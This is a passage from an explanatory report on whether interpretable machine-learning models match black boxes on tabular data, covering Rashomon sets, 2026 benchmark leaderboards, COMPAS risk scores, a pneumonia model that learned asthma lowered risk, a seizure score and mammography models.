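| FasterRisk | Points | No | Minutes, for many scoring systems at once |
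| Explainable boosting machine | Curves | No | Work per round grows with the number of cases and features |

### Listing all the good models

A doctor or loan officer who can read a model will often see something wrong with it. Rudin and colleagues say that users are rarely satisfied with the first interpretable model they get. With the methods above, the analyst must turn each complaint into a new constraint and rerun the search, perhaps many times.

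Alternatively, a search can find the whole Rashomon set of a simple class and let people choose from it. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to do this. The search must keep every list within the margin, so it can discard fewer lists. In the earlier example, the best score was 0.33 and longer lists starting with the two rules scored at least 0.335. With a margin of 0.01, any list scoring up to 0.34 belongs in the set, so the search can't yet discard the 298 lists with one more rule.

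TreeFARMS lists all the good small trees for a dataset, and similar tools exist for additive models and scoring systems. Rudin and colleagues say that these tools take minutes for most reasonably sized problems, and can sample the good models if there are too many to list. The program TimberTrek displays the 1,365 best small trees for the COMPAS re-arrest data. A criminologist could discard every tree that treats a longer criminal record as a good sign, then pick the one with the smallest difference in error rates between racial groups, without having included either requirement in the original search.

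More recent work has extended these tools. Jabbar Zare and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Arslan and colleagues for listing good decision trees, and another by Langlade and colleagues that can establish some properties of a Rashomon set without listing its members. They add that methods for rule lists and rule sets still scale poorly as the margin, the number of candidate rules or the permitted length grows.

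### What the search costs

In their benchmark, Billa and colleagues found that methods that explicitly look for small models take significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". A few extra minutes or even hours hardly matter to a bank that trains one credit model a year, but they matter more to an analyst who has to repeat the search for dozens of settings, or whose table is too large for the search to finish. An unfinished search still returns a model, but without proof that it is the best.

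People's time probably costs more, because someone has to choose the candidate rules or cut-offs and review the results with people who know the field. Rudin and colleagues also recommend training black boxes first, as a benchmark, and then looking for an interpretable model that matches them, starting with additive models because they are the easiest to fit. A bank that follows this advice also pays for a black box, even if it never uses it to make a decision.

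There is also a cost to the people whose cases the model decides. Two models that are each 70% accurate can disagree about 60% of applicants if they make their errors on different people. Semenova, Chen and colleagues give an upper limit on how often two good models disagree on average, counting models that make identical predictions as one:

2(L + θ)(1 − L − θ) + 2θ,

where L is the best model's error. With a margin of 0.01, the limit is about 8% if the best model's error is 2%, but about 45% if it is 30%. These are limits, and real disagreement may be much lower. Still, the noise that makes a simple model more likely to exist also leaves more room for an applicant's result to depend on which good model the bank happened to choose.

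Good black-box models can also disagree about the same applicant, but their disagreement is harder to measure. If a bank can list every good small decision tree, it can count how many would approve an applicant and ask a loan officer to review the cases where the trees disagree. With a black box, it can only retrain the model many times on resampled data and count the approvals among whichever models result.

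## Do interpretable models match complex models on tabular data?

The Rashomon argument gives a reason to expect accurate simple models where outcomes are noisy, but only experiments can show how often such models exist. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin claims that for structured data with meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex classifiers (deep neural networks, boosted trees, random forests) and much simpler ones (logistic regression, rule lists) after preprocessing.

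Evidence against Rudin's claim would be a large collection of tables, chosen before anyone knew the results, on most of which the best readable model trails by a margin that matters. Rudin doesn't specify how big that margin is. The analysts would also have to prepare the data as carefully for the readable model as for the black box. One table on which boosted trees win easily doesn't refute the claim, because Rudin says "often".

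In an appendix, Rudin makes a broader claim that is easier to test, that for most problems of this kind algorithms perform similarly, none clearly dominates, and tuning one algorithm can matter more than switching to another. Rudin blames publishing culture for the opposite impression. Reviewers often reject papers that report small gains, so researchers have a reason to pick favourable datasets and tune competing methods carelessly. Researchers who invent interpretable models have similar incentives, since they want to show that their model matches a black box. The best evidence therefore comes from benchmarks that run the same tests on many methods.

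### Neural networks were the easier test

For years, neural networks did worse on tabular data than boosted trees, so a simple model that matched a network had not necessarily matched the best black box. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) shows how much the choice of black box matters. It measures performance by macro F1, which is the F1 score averaged over the classes. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and a perfect model scores 1.

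| Task | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (census) | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| Bank customers who leave | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.870 | 0.942 |
| Phases of a gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.632 | 0.638 |
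| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

The better of the two simple models comes within 0.03 of the neural network on six of the seven tasks, and beats it on credit risk. It comes within 0.03 of XGBoost on only three. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), by the same team, reports plain accuracy for two of the tasks. On the census data, the tree gets 85.1%, the network 85.0% and XGBoost 86.9%. Comparing the tree only with the network would show no loss of accuracy, even though the tree makes 18 more mistakes per 1,000 people than XGBoost.

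The table is also somewhat unfair to interpretable models. It leaves out the explainable boosting machine, and Rudin objects to comparing CART, a tree algorithm from 1984, with a modern black box. On the other hand, a tree that scores 0.844 on the forest cover dataset, which has 581,012 rows, may be far too big to read.

### Where the models rank in 2026

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, launched a public leaderboard that they update as new models appear. They picked 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, a system from chess, and treats each comparison on a dataset as a match that the model with the lower error wins. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected share of wins is

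1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. A random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1,000.

Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a web page that copies the leaderboard, ranked the best version of each of 18 kinds of system on 10 June 2026. The explainable boosting machine was 16th and linear models were last. The final column below is calculated from the formula.

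| Model | Kind | Rating | Expected wins against the explainable boosting machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Tabular foundation model | 1,673 | 91% |
| TabICLv2 | Tabular foundation model | 1,596 | 87% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,433 | 72% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,375 | 64% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive model | 1,272 | – |
| Random forest | Many trees | 1,171 | 36% |
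| Linear or logistic regression | Linear model | 962 | 14% |

An analyst's choice of interpretable model matters a lot. The leading additive model usually beats a tuned random forest, which is a black box, but loses to the best boosted trees about 70% of the time. Linear models lose to those boosted trees about 94% of the time.

The top of the leaderboard has changed since then. Prior Labs reported in *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) that its new model had a rating of 1,866. A version called Thinking, which uses more computation on each table, had 1,910, the highest of 89 methods. TabICLv2 had 1,565 and LightGBM 1,404. *TabAbax* (November 2026) includes a leaderboard of 99 methods, on which a system called Kumo-Tabular has a rating of 1,957.

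Ratings from different dates aren't strictly comparable because each depends on the other methods on the leaderboard. LightGBM's rating fell by 29 points between June and September, probably because stronger methods had been added. If the explainable boosting machine is still about 160 points below LightGBM, TabPFN-3.5 would beat the explainable boosting machine about 97% of the time.

These results contradict the appendix's claim that no algorithm clearly dominates. In September, every method in the top ten was either a tabular foundation model or an automated system that combines many models. Rudin wrote before tabular foundation models existed, when the claim was easier to defend.

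Some of the same people build TabPFN and run the TabArena benchmark, which is one reason for caution. *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* raises this concern, though its author sees no sign of anything improper. Foundation models from other organisations also rank above boosted trees, so the overall order doesn't depend on TabPFN.

### How big are the gaps?

A rating shows how often a model wins but not by how much. TabArena also reports *improvability*, the share of a model's error that would disappear if the analyst switched to the best method for each dataset:

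improvability = (model's error − best method's error) / model's error.

Prior Labs gives both measures separately for smaller and larger tables.

| Training rows | Datasets | TabPFN-3.5's lead over LightGBM | Expected wins | Improvability, LightGBM | Improvability, TabPFN-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 10,000 | 36 | 424 points | 92% | 18.1% | 9.0% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 15 | 721 points | 98% | 12.4% | 2.1% |

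If each pair of averages described one typical dataset, LightGBM's error would be about 11% higher than TabPFN-3.5's on the smaller tables and about 12% higher on the larger ones. TabPFN-3.5's advantage is therefore nearly the same size on both, even though its lead in the ratings is much larger on large tables. It probably wins more often on large tables because chance affects each result less.

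To turn these percentages into something a bank could use, it helps to know how TabArena measures error. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record performance, it uses AUC, the ranking measure defined earlier, for the 30 yes-or-no tasks. Suppose the best method for some table has an AUC of 0.880, so its error is 0.120. LightGBM's average improvability on classification tasks is 18.8%, which would make its error

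0.120 / (1 − 0.188) ≈ 0.148

and its AUC 0.852. TabPFN-3.5's average of 8.9% gives an AUC of 0.868. On this imaginary but fairly typical table, the black boxes differ by 1.6 points of AUC. The explainable boosting machine would presumably be somewhat below 0.852, but its rating can't show how far.

Improvability can also exaggerate small differences between models. On two of the datasets, one about contaminated hazelnut spread and the other about bankrupt Polish companies, AUC can exceed 0.997. If one model reaches 0.999 and another 0.998, the second has twice the error and an improvability of 50%, although almost nobody would notice the difference in use. Prior Labs found that these two datasets account for most of the difference in average improvability between TabPFN-3.5 and a rival, TabFM+.

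The gap therefore varies a lot between datasets. In experiments by Heile and colleagues, a single readable tree nearly matched XGBoost on credit and re-arrest data but not on wine quality, which fits the argument about noise. Rudin's "often" seems right for datasets with noisy outcomes, but as a claim about tabular data in general it looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2018. The weakest part seems to be her use of logistic regression as an example of a simple classifier that performs about as well as complex ones.

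### Comparing interpretable models with one another

Kruschel and colleagues reach a conclusion closer to Rudin's in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (2025), which concentrates on modern additive models. Billa and colleagues describe its evidence against the trade-off as strong, but point out that it covers a narrow set of datasets and omits several other types of interpretable model. The paper also predates the foundation models that now lead TabArena. Its conclusion is still partly compatible with the leaderboard, because if an additive model matches the black boxes on many datasets, accuracy doesn't generally require a black box, even if the additive model loses on most of the others.

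Billa and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of twelve methods. They tested nine on 137 regression datasets, where the outcome is a number, and seven on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes; four methods were in both groups. They tried up to 50 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and limited decision trees to six levels.

For regression, the order was clear. The explainable boosting machine came first. Symbolic regression (a search for a short formula that fits the data), additive neural networks, and a polynomial model that drops unneeded terms were next. Ordinary linear models, decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods came last. A dataset's characteristics also helped predict which method would do best. For example, all the methods did about equally well when one feature was strongly correlated with the outcome, and linear models fell behind when relationships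 were curved.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the methods had no stable ranking. The explainable boosting machine had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly, but the other methods' scores overlapped. Even after sorting the datasets by size, class balance and several measures of difficulty, the researchers couldn't reliably predict which method would do best.

There was still usually a noticeable gap between the best and worst methods on each dataset, but the best method varied from one dataset to another. A bank that tried only logistic regression could therefore miss another interpretable model that suits its data much better. Billa and colleagues advise training several interpretable models.

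The study included no black box, so it can't measure the accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes. If every interpretable method scored 0.80 on a dataset, the best black box might score 0.80 or 0.90. The regression results do imply that comparing a black box with a linear model will often overstate this gap, because a more accurate interpretable model was available. Rudin's sentence is about classifiers, not regression.

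### Foundation models with a readable last step

Some researchers have tried to keep the accuracy of strong neural networks while making the final calculation readable. The first three designs below run every case through a neural network before the readable step, whereas the hybrids described earlier handle some cases without the black box.

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, make the prediction a weighted average of past outcomes. Their method, KernelICL, uses the foundation model TabICL to turn each row *x* into a list of numbers, *h*(*x*). It then gives past cases more weight the closer their numbers are to the new applicant's:

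prediction = Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−γ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖²).

Here yᵢ is 1 if past borrower *i* repaid and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose four past borrowers have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and all but the third repaid. The predicted chance of repayment is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 80%, and a loan officer can look up all four files.

If the weight is spread over thousands of borrowers, nobody can check them all. Miftachov and colleagues therefore report the *perplexity* of the weights, roughly the number of past cases that effectively count. It is about 3.6 in this example and would be 1,000 if 1,000 borrowers counted equally. On 55 datasets, KernelICL performed about as well as existing tabular foundation models.

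The function *h* remains opaque. The loan officer can see which past borrowers the model matches with the applicant, but not why it places them close together. The weights don't fully show each past borrower's influence either, because *h* depends on the whole training table, including the outcomes. A borrower with almost no weight could still affect the prediction by changing the weights of others.

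Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, end with a linear model instead. Their method, TICL³, works like this:

1. Fit one linear model to the foundation model's predictions for the whole training table.
2. For each new applicant, use the foundation model's internal representation to find the most similar training rows.
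3. Fit a second linear model to the errors that the first one makes on those rows.
4. Add the two sets of weights, and use the result to score the applicant.

For example, the first model might subtract 0.10 for each missed payment and the second a further 0.04, so each missed payment lowers this applicant's score by 0.14. This closely resembles a global surrogate with a local correction, since both linear models learn from the foundation model's outputs. But here the linear model makes the decision, so the weights the applicant sees are the ones that produced the score.

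TICL³ trailed TabICLv2 by 1.1 percentage points over 386 evaluations and beat CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, in 266 of them. But Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the weights don't explain how the features affected which rows the model chose as similar or how it fitted the weights. An applicant with one fewer missed payment might match different past borrowers and get different weights, so the 0.14 doesn't reliably predict what would change. Two applicants can also have different weights for the same feature, so an auditor has no single formula to inspect.

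In a third design, the analyst trains an ordinary neural network on the table. Elhadri and colleagues add a *sparse autoencoder*, which converts the network's internal activity into a larger set of features, few of which should be active at once. The final prediction is a weighted sum of these features. To interpret each feature, another algorithm looks for a rule that describes the training cases in which that feature is most active. One rule from the census data is "aged 20 or under and working 24 hours a week or less".

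This model, XNNTab, scored about the same as the plain network but below XGBoost on six of the seven tasks. The largest difference was 0.064, on forest cover. Elhadri and colleagues call it fully interpretable, which seems too strong. The weights are exact, but the rules are post-hoc descriptions of features the neural network computes. The rule above covers only 43% of the cases that strongly activate its feature. Some features have no rule but still contribute to predictions. A reader would also have to consider about 29 active features for an average person in the census data, and 115 for an average case in the forest data.

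Miftachov and colleagues describe GAMformer, a 2024 method in which a pretrained network outputs one curve per feature, so the result is an ordinary additive model. The opaque network only produces the curves, which a bank could inspect or correct before using them. Like any additive model without pair terms, the model misses interactions between features.

The complex models that all these readable designs are trying to match also keep improving. TICL³ came within 1.1 points of TabICLv2, but TabPFN-3.5's rating on TabArena is about 300 points higher than TabICLv2's. TabPFN-3.5-Thinking is available only through Prior Labs' online service, so for outsiders it is a black box in both of Rudin's senses.

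### Applying benchmark results to one table

A bank usually has one table to worry about, and an average over many can be misleading. In the F1 results above, the better simple model trails XGBoost by 0.061 on average. The gap is 0.015 for credit risk and 0.190 for gestures. The average is too pessimistic for a lender and far too optimistic for someone building a gesture sensor. (The gesture data consists of movement measurements, so it may not be the kind of table that Rudin had in mind.)

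Tuning can also account for much of a reported gap. Tuning LightGBM and combining several tuned versions raised its September rating from 1,178 with default settings to 1,404. This 226-point gain is larger than the 161-point gap between tuned LightGBM and the tuned explainable boosting machine in June, which supports Rudin's remark that tuning can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Settings also affect comparisons between interpretable models. In a study by its inventors, one additive neural network could outperform the explainable boosting machine, whereas Billa and colleagues found that the explainable boosting machine was often better. They attribute the difference to the earlier study's settings, which didn't allow the explainable boosting machine any terms for pairs of features.

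Most of these comparisons split the rows at random, but a lender trains on past borrowers and predicts future ones. *Beyond IID* (2026) describes two people working with the same fraud data. One wants to find undetected fraud among past transactions, so a random split is a fair test. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens and needs to test on transactions later than the training data, because a random split would make some models look better than they are.

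The paper's benchmark, BeyondArena, has 142 datasets, including some that test models on later periods and others that test them on groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Foundation models did well on tables with up to 100,000 rows, but older methods were still ahead on very large tables and on new groups. TabPFN-3.5 has since narrowed these gaps. The eleven models tested included linear models but not the explainable boosting machine, the leading additive model, so the results don't show how well it performs on later periods or new groups.

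Billa and colleagues repeated their comparison with test sets whose outcomes differed systematically from the training data. In regression, for instance, they trained the models on three quarters of the range of outcomes and tested them on the remaining quarter. The explainable boosting machine, symbolic regression and the additive neural network still ranked highest, but decision trees and the polynomial model dropped in the ranking. A hospital that expects its patient population to change might therefore prefer a different interpretable model than a hospital that doesn't.

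A benchmark's "interpretable" entry may also be hard to read. A tree of six levels can have 64 end points. The explainable boosting machine's rating on TabArena is for a tuned version that combines several models. Such a combination is still a sum of curves and pair terms, which a person could read as a single model, if it averages the models' log-odds, but not if it averages their probabilities. A bank that wants one set of curves may therefore get slightly less accuracy than the tuned version on the leaderboard.

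### What a fixed dataset leaves out

Rudin's deeper objection to benchmarks is that they hold the data fixed. In a real project, analysts train a model, find something odd in the results, correct the data and train again. A model that people can read may make problems easier to notice, so interpretability could improve accuracy in a way that tests on a fixed dataset would not measure.

Her example is the New York electricity project, which she and her colleagues described in a 2010 paper on predicting manhole events in Manhattan. Repairing the data helped more there than switching algorithms, which changed performance by at most 1%. A benchmark would not show which algorithms help people find errors in the data. Suppose the repairs were worth five percentage points (an invented figure). A benchmark on the original table would show only the one-point difference between algorithms. On the repaired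 table, every algorithm would gain the five points, including those that would never have helped anybody find the errors.

Once the team has repaired the data, a black box can learn from it too, which limits the argument. A bank could use a readable model to find the faults and then train boosted trees on the corrected table. Rudin answers that small models were still the most accurate at the end of the New York project. But no comparison team worked on the same records with a black box and post-hoc explanations.

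Benchmark curators do some of this repair work. For BeyondArena, they checked every dataset by hand, rejected most of the 1,128 they had collected, and created new features where the task needed them, sometimes by following the best entries in a public competition. This partly meets Rudin's condition that models should be compared after preprocessing. However, every model gets the same finished table, and nobody can return to the raw records after seeing what a particular model has learned.

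In a direct test, organisers would give several teams the same raw records and the same amount of time, but restrict half of them to interpretable models. They would then compare the teams' final predictions on new cases. This would take far more work than running another algorithm on 51 prepared tables, and it would need enough teams to separate the effect of the models from the skill of the analysts.

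## What has happened in criminal justice and medicine?

Benchmarks measure how well models predict, but not what happens when a court or hospital acts on the predictions. The best-documented case is COMPAS, the commercial risk score that Rudin uses as her main example of an unnecessary black box.

### What COMPAS calculates

Northpointe, now called equivant, developed the COMPAS software. The news organisation ProPublica investigated its use in Broward County, Florida, in *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) and set out its methods in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Most people booked into the county's jail answer a questionnaire. The software then gives each person scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of a new offence, a violent offence and a missed court date. Scores of 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county uses the scores mainly to decide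 whom to release before trial.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, quote the formula for the violence score from the company's guide. In tidier notation, it is

raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance.

The guide doesn't give the weights. The last three terms are subscales that each combine several answers, and outsiders don't know how. One question is how hard it is for the person to find a job that pays above the minimum wage.

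In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that Northpointe considers COMPAS a trade secret (*Layered Opacity*, 2022). The company says that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and logic. Rudin and her co-authors respond in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), a reply to their critics, that the person being scored has no such access. They add that the company was by then trying to make the model public under a patent.

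### A rule list with about the same accuracy

Rudin reports that the three-rule list from CORELS, which uses only age, sex and prior offences, is as accurate as COMPAS. The comparison comes from Angelino and colleagues, who split 6,907 Broward County records into ten parts and tested CORELS on each part after training it on the other nine. Its lists were right on 66.5% of test cases on average, and COMPAS was right on 66.0%, a difference of about 35 people, when a medium or high score is counted as a prediction of arrest.

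Seven of the ten lists resembled the three-rule list, and three had an extra rule for people aged 23 to 25, so the 66.5% figure describes the method more than any one list. When the researchers also let CORELS use race, none of the resulting lists used it.

People with no training predict recidivism almost as accurately as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, showed short descriptions of defendants to 400 people recruited online. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* gives these participants' accuracy as 62%, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that a linear model with two features performed nearly as well as COMPAS.

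All these figures are low. ProPublica's own table works out at 65% accuracy for COMPAS, and predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right 55% of the time. Even that ten-point advantage is probably too large. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people without a full two-year follow-up only if they hadn't reoffended. Correcting the mistake lowers the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, so "no arrest" for everyone would be right 63.8% of the time. If COMPAS's error rates stay the same among those who reoffend and those who don't, its accuracy becomes

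0.638 × 67.7% + 0.362 × 62.6% ≈ 65.8%,

only two points better. (COMPAS does rank people better than chance. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.68.)

Three rules can match COMPAS partly because COMPAS isn't very accurate. Angelino and colleagues say that current justice data don't support highly accurate predictions. The case is good evidence that courts don't need a secret formula to predict re-arrest from such data, but much weaker evidence about problems where some models predict well and others don't.

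Claims of large improvements in this field therefore need explaining. Michigan planned to start testing a new prisoner classification system on 1 December 2026, using technology from the nonprofit Recidiviz. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that officials expect its predictions of violence to be about 30% more accurate, but they didn't explain the calculation in their announcement. For a model that is 65% accurate, that could mean 30% more correct predictions, which would raise accuracy to 84.5%, or 30% fewer errors, which would raise it to 75.5%.

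### How many entries can go wrong?

Rudin's argument about typing errors assumes that all 130 or more answers feed into the score, which the company, equivant, disputes. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of the 137 items measure a person's needs and that the risk score has only six inputs, probably counting each subscale as one input. Rudin and her co-authors have since accepted that the violence score uses at most 26 items.

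| Entries that affect the score | Forms with at least one error, if 1% of entries are wrong |
|---|---|
| 130 (Rudin's original figure) | 73% |
| 26 (violence score) | 23% |
| 6 (company's count) | 6% |
| 3 (rule list) | 3% |

An error rate of 23% would still be serious, although many errors would be too small to change a decision. The harder problem for a defendant is proving that an error mattered. A parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake afterwards, but couldn't show that it had affected his score because he couldn't redo the calculation.

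A readable model doesn't prevent typing errors. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system, and the defendant was released before trial and murdered a bystander. But if the formula is published, a lawyer or prosecutor who spots a wrong entry can work out the correct score in a minute.

### ProPublica's surrogate

ProPublica wanted to know whether black defendants got higher COMPAS scores than similar white defendants. It fitted a logistic regression to predict whether COMPAS had rated each of 6,172 people medium or high risk. The features were race, sex, three age bands, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. Because the regression was fitted to COMPAS's outputs, Rudin treats it as a surrogate.

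ProPublica's main result was that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, other things being equal. The regression's coefficients imply a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score for a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and doesn't reoffend. The chance for an otherwise identical black man is 25.9%, which is 45% more. With five prior offences, the chances are 45% for the white man and 57% for the black man, a relative difference of only 26%.

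Rudin and colleagues reproduced the large coefficient for race but think ProPublica drew the wrong conclusion from it. Their main objection concerns age. If COMPAS adds up separate terms, people with no record should have the lowest score for their age, so the lowest scores at each age show how the model uses age. In a 2018 draft of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, they estimate that each extra year lowers the raw score for general reoffending by 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. By this estimate, someone aged 26 scores 0.74 higher than someone aged 44 with the same record, but ProPublica's regression puts both in the same age band. Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants, so part of the effect of age could have appeared in the regression as an effect of race.

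They then subtracted the age term from the scores and tried to predict what was left. With boosted trees, adding race to the features reduced the typical error only from 0.521 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after controlling for age and criminal history.

A weak dependence could still matter to a defendant. For two groups of equal size, that reduction in error corresponds to an average gap of roughly

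2 × √(0.521² − 0.506²) ≈ 0.25

raw points, about as much as four years of age make to a young defendant's score. The researchers also lacked all 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, some of which may correlate with race. They acknowledge that only the company can check their hypotheses. When Northpointe pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests and not charges, they redid part of the analysis and found a clearer link with criminal history than before.

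In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica defends its regression by saying that it was looking for a relationship between race and high scores, which didn't require reconstructing the formula. The choice of features supports this, since one of them was whether a person later reoffended, which couldn't have been an input to COMPAS. On this reading, the regression is what Rudin would call a summary of predictions, and she doesn't object to those. But the age bands are a problem even for a summary, because two people in the same band may not be similar. ProPublica also claimed more than a summary can support when its article's subtitle called the software "biased against blacks". Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argue in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica failed to show this.

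Anyone can calculate ProPublica's best-known finding from the scores and the outcomes, without the regression. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had given a low score to 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants. Northpointe's defenders can point to the similar reoffending rates among defendants with medium or high scores, which were 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

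Replacing COMPAS with the rule list wouldn't remove the difference in error rates, because Angelino and colleagues found almost the same difference in the rule lists. Even the single rule "predict arrest at 24 or under" produces gaps of about ten points in the same directions. Readable models do let people see where the gaps come from. Black defendants in the data are younger and have more prior crimes on average (4.4 compared with 2.6). People can then argue about whether a court should use those facts, and how far to trust them. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) warns that datasets of this kind can contain numerous measurement biases and errors.

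### Asthma and pneumonia

In medicine, the standard example is a model that gave patients with asthma a low risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a method that learned readable rules from the same data had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

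The pattern was real. Hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have withheld the treatment that kept their death rate low. Testing the network on more past patients would not have revealed the problem, because those with asthma had received the same treatment.

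The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, but they worried that it had learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. They chose logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate.

Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with some two-feature terms on 14,199 pneumonia patients. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for their own logistic regression, so making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. It too had linked asthma to lower risk, but this time a doctor could see the term and remove or redraw it. The model also gave low risks to patients with chest pain or heart disease, probably for the same reason.

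This case supports Rudin's argument better than COMPAS does, because the readable model exposed a fault that could have killed people. A post-hoc explanation of the network might have exposed it too, but the researchers would have had to trust the explanation. Even with the readable model, somebody had to know how hospitals treat asthma to realise that the asthma term was dangerous.

### A score for seizures

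Doctors have used points-based scores for decades, usually choosing the points by hand. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) built a score called 2HELPS2B with RiskSLIM, the algorithm that searches for whole-number points. Some seriously ill patients have seizures that are visible only on an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Monitoring everyone for days would be expensive, so doctors use 2HELPS2B to decide who needs it.

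| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Repeating pattern faster than two cycles per second | 1 |
| Isolated epileptic discharges | 1 |
| Certain patterns that are one-sided or independent on the two sides | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| Previous seizure | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

The estimated risk of a seizure is about 5% at 0 points, 12% at 1, 27% at 2, 50% at 3, 73% at 4, 88% at 5 and at least 95% at 6 or more. In tests on 5,427 recordings, the score had an AUC of 0.82, and its predicted risks differed from the observed rates by 2.7 percentage points on average. A 2020 validation study suggested monitoring patients for one hour if they score 0, twelve hours if they score 1, and at least a day if they score 2 or more, to keep the chance of missing a seizure below 5%.

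A doctor can calculate the score in seconds and see which finding raised it. But a specialist trained to recognise patterns on an EEG must first identify the findings, which is the difficult step.

### Mammograms

When the data are images, a neural network usually has to extract the features. Mirai, one such network, uses a woman's mammograms to estimate her risk of developing breast cancer over the next one to five years. Its encoder converts each view into a list of numbers, and another part combines the views. *Mammo-FM* (2025) describes Mirai as accurate, but with internal features that have no clear clinical meaning.

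AsymMirai, by Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), keeps Mirai's encoder and replaces the rest with a simple comparison of the left and right breasts. It locates where they differ and bases the risk score on the size of the difference. Radiologists also look for asymmetry, and they can see which spot determined the score. If that spot is a scar from earlier surgery, they can discount it.

Donnelly and colleagues compared AsymMirai with Mirai on 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients. The two models' scores for one-year risk had a correlation of 0.68, so AsymMirai accounts for slightly under half of the variation in Mirai's scores (0.68² ≈ 0.46). That would make it a poor surrogate, but it can also be used as a risk model on its own.

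| Prediction | Mirai's AUC | AsymMirai's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer within one year | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Cancer within five years | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Both differences in the table are statistically significant. The gap is the same at five years, when cancer is harder to predict, although the argument that noisy outcomes favour simple models might suggest it would be smaller. A clinic therefore has to choose between a model that ranks patients' risk more accurately and one whose reasons it can check. AsymMirai did much better, with a three-year AUC of 0.92, for patients in whom it highlighted the same tissue year after year, but there were only 183 of them.

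AsymMirai is also only partly interpretable because its encoder is still a neural network. A radiologist can see where the model detects a difference between the breasts, but not always which features that difference is based on.

More recent work has followed both of Rudin's paths. *Mammo-FM* gives Mirai and AsymMirai a new encoder trained on mammograms paired with radiologists' reports, which may make its internal features easier to relate to medical terms. However, both new versions were trained to reproduce the original Mirai's risk scores, so they may also reproduce some of its errors. *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models* (2026) explains Mirai after training, without changing it. The method searches many mammograms for recurring visual patterns and tests which ones correlate with a high predicted risk. This tells a researcher more than a heat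 map of a single image, but a pattern can correlate with high predictions without causing them, just as race can correlate with high COMPAS scores.

### Networks that compare images with examples

Rudin's own proposal for images is the prototype network, the kind of bird classifier described earlier, which compares parts of a photograph with examples from its training images. It classifies a new photograph like this:

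1. Compare each part of the photograph with every stored example.
2. Record the highest similarity for each example.
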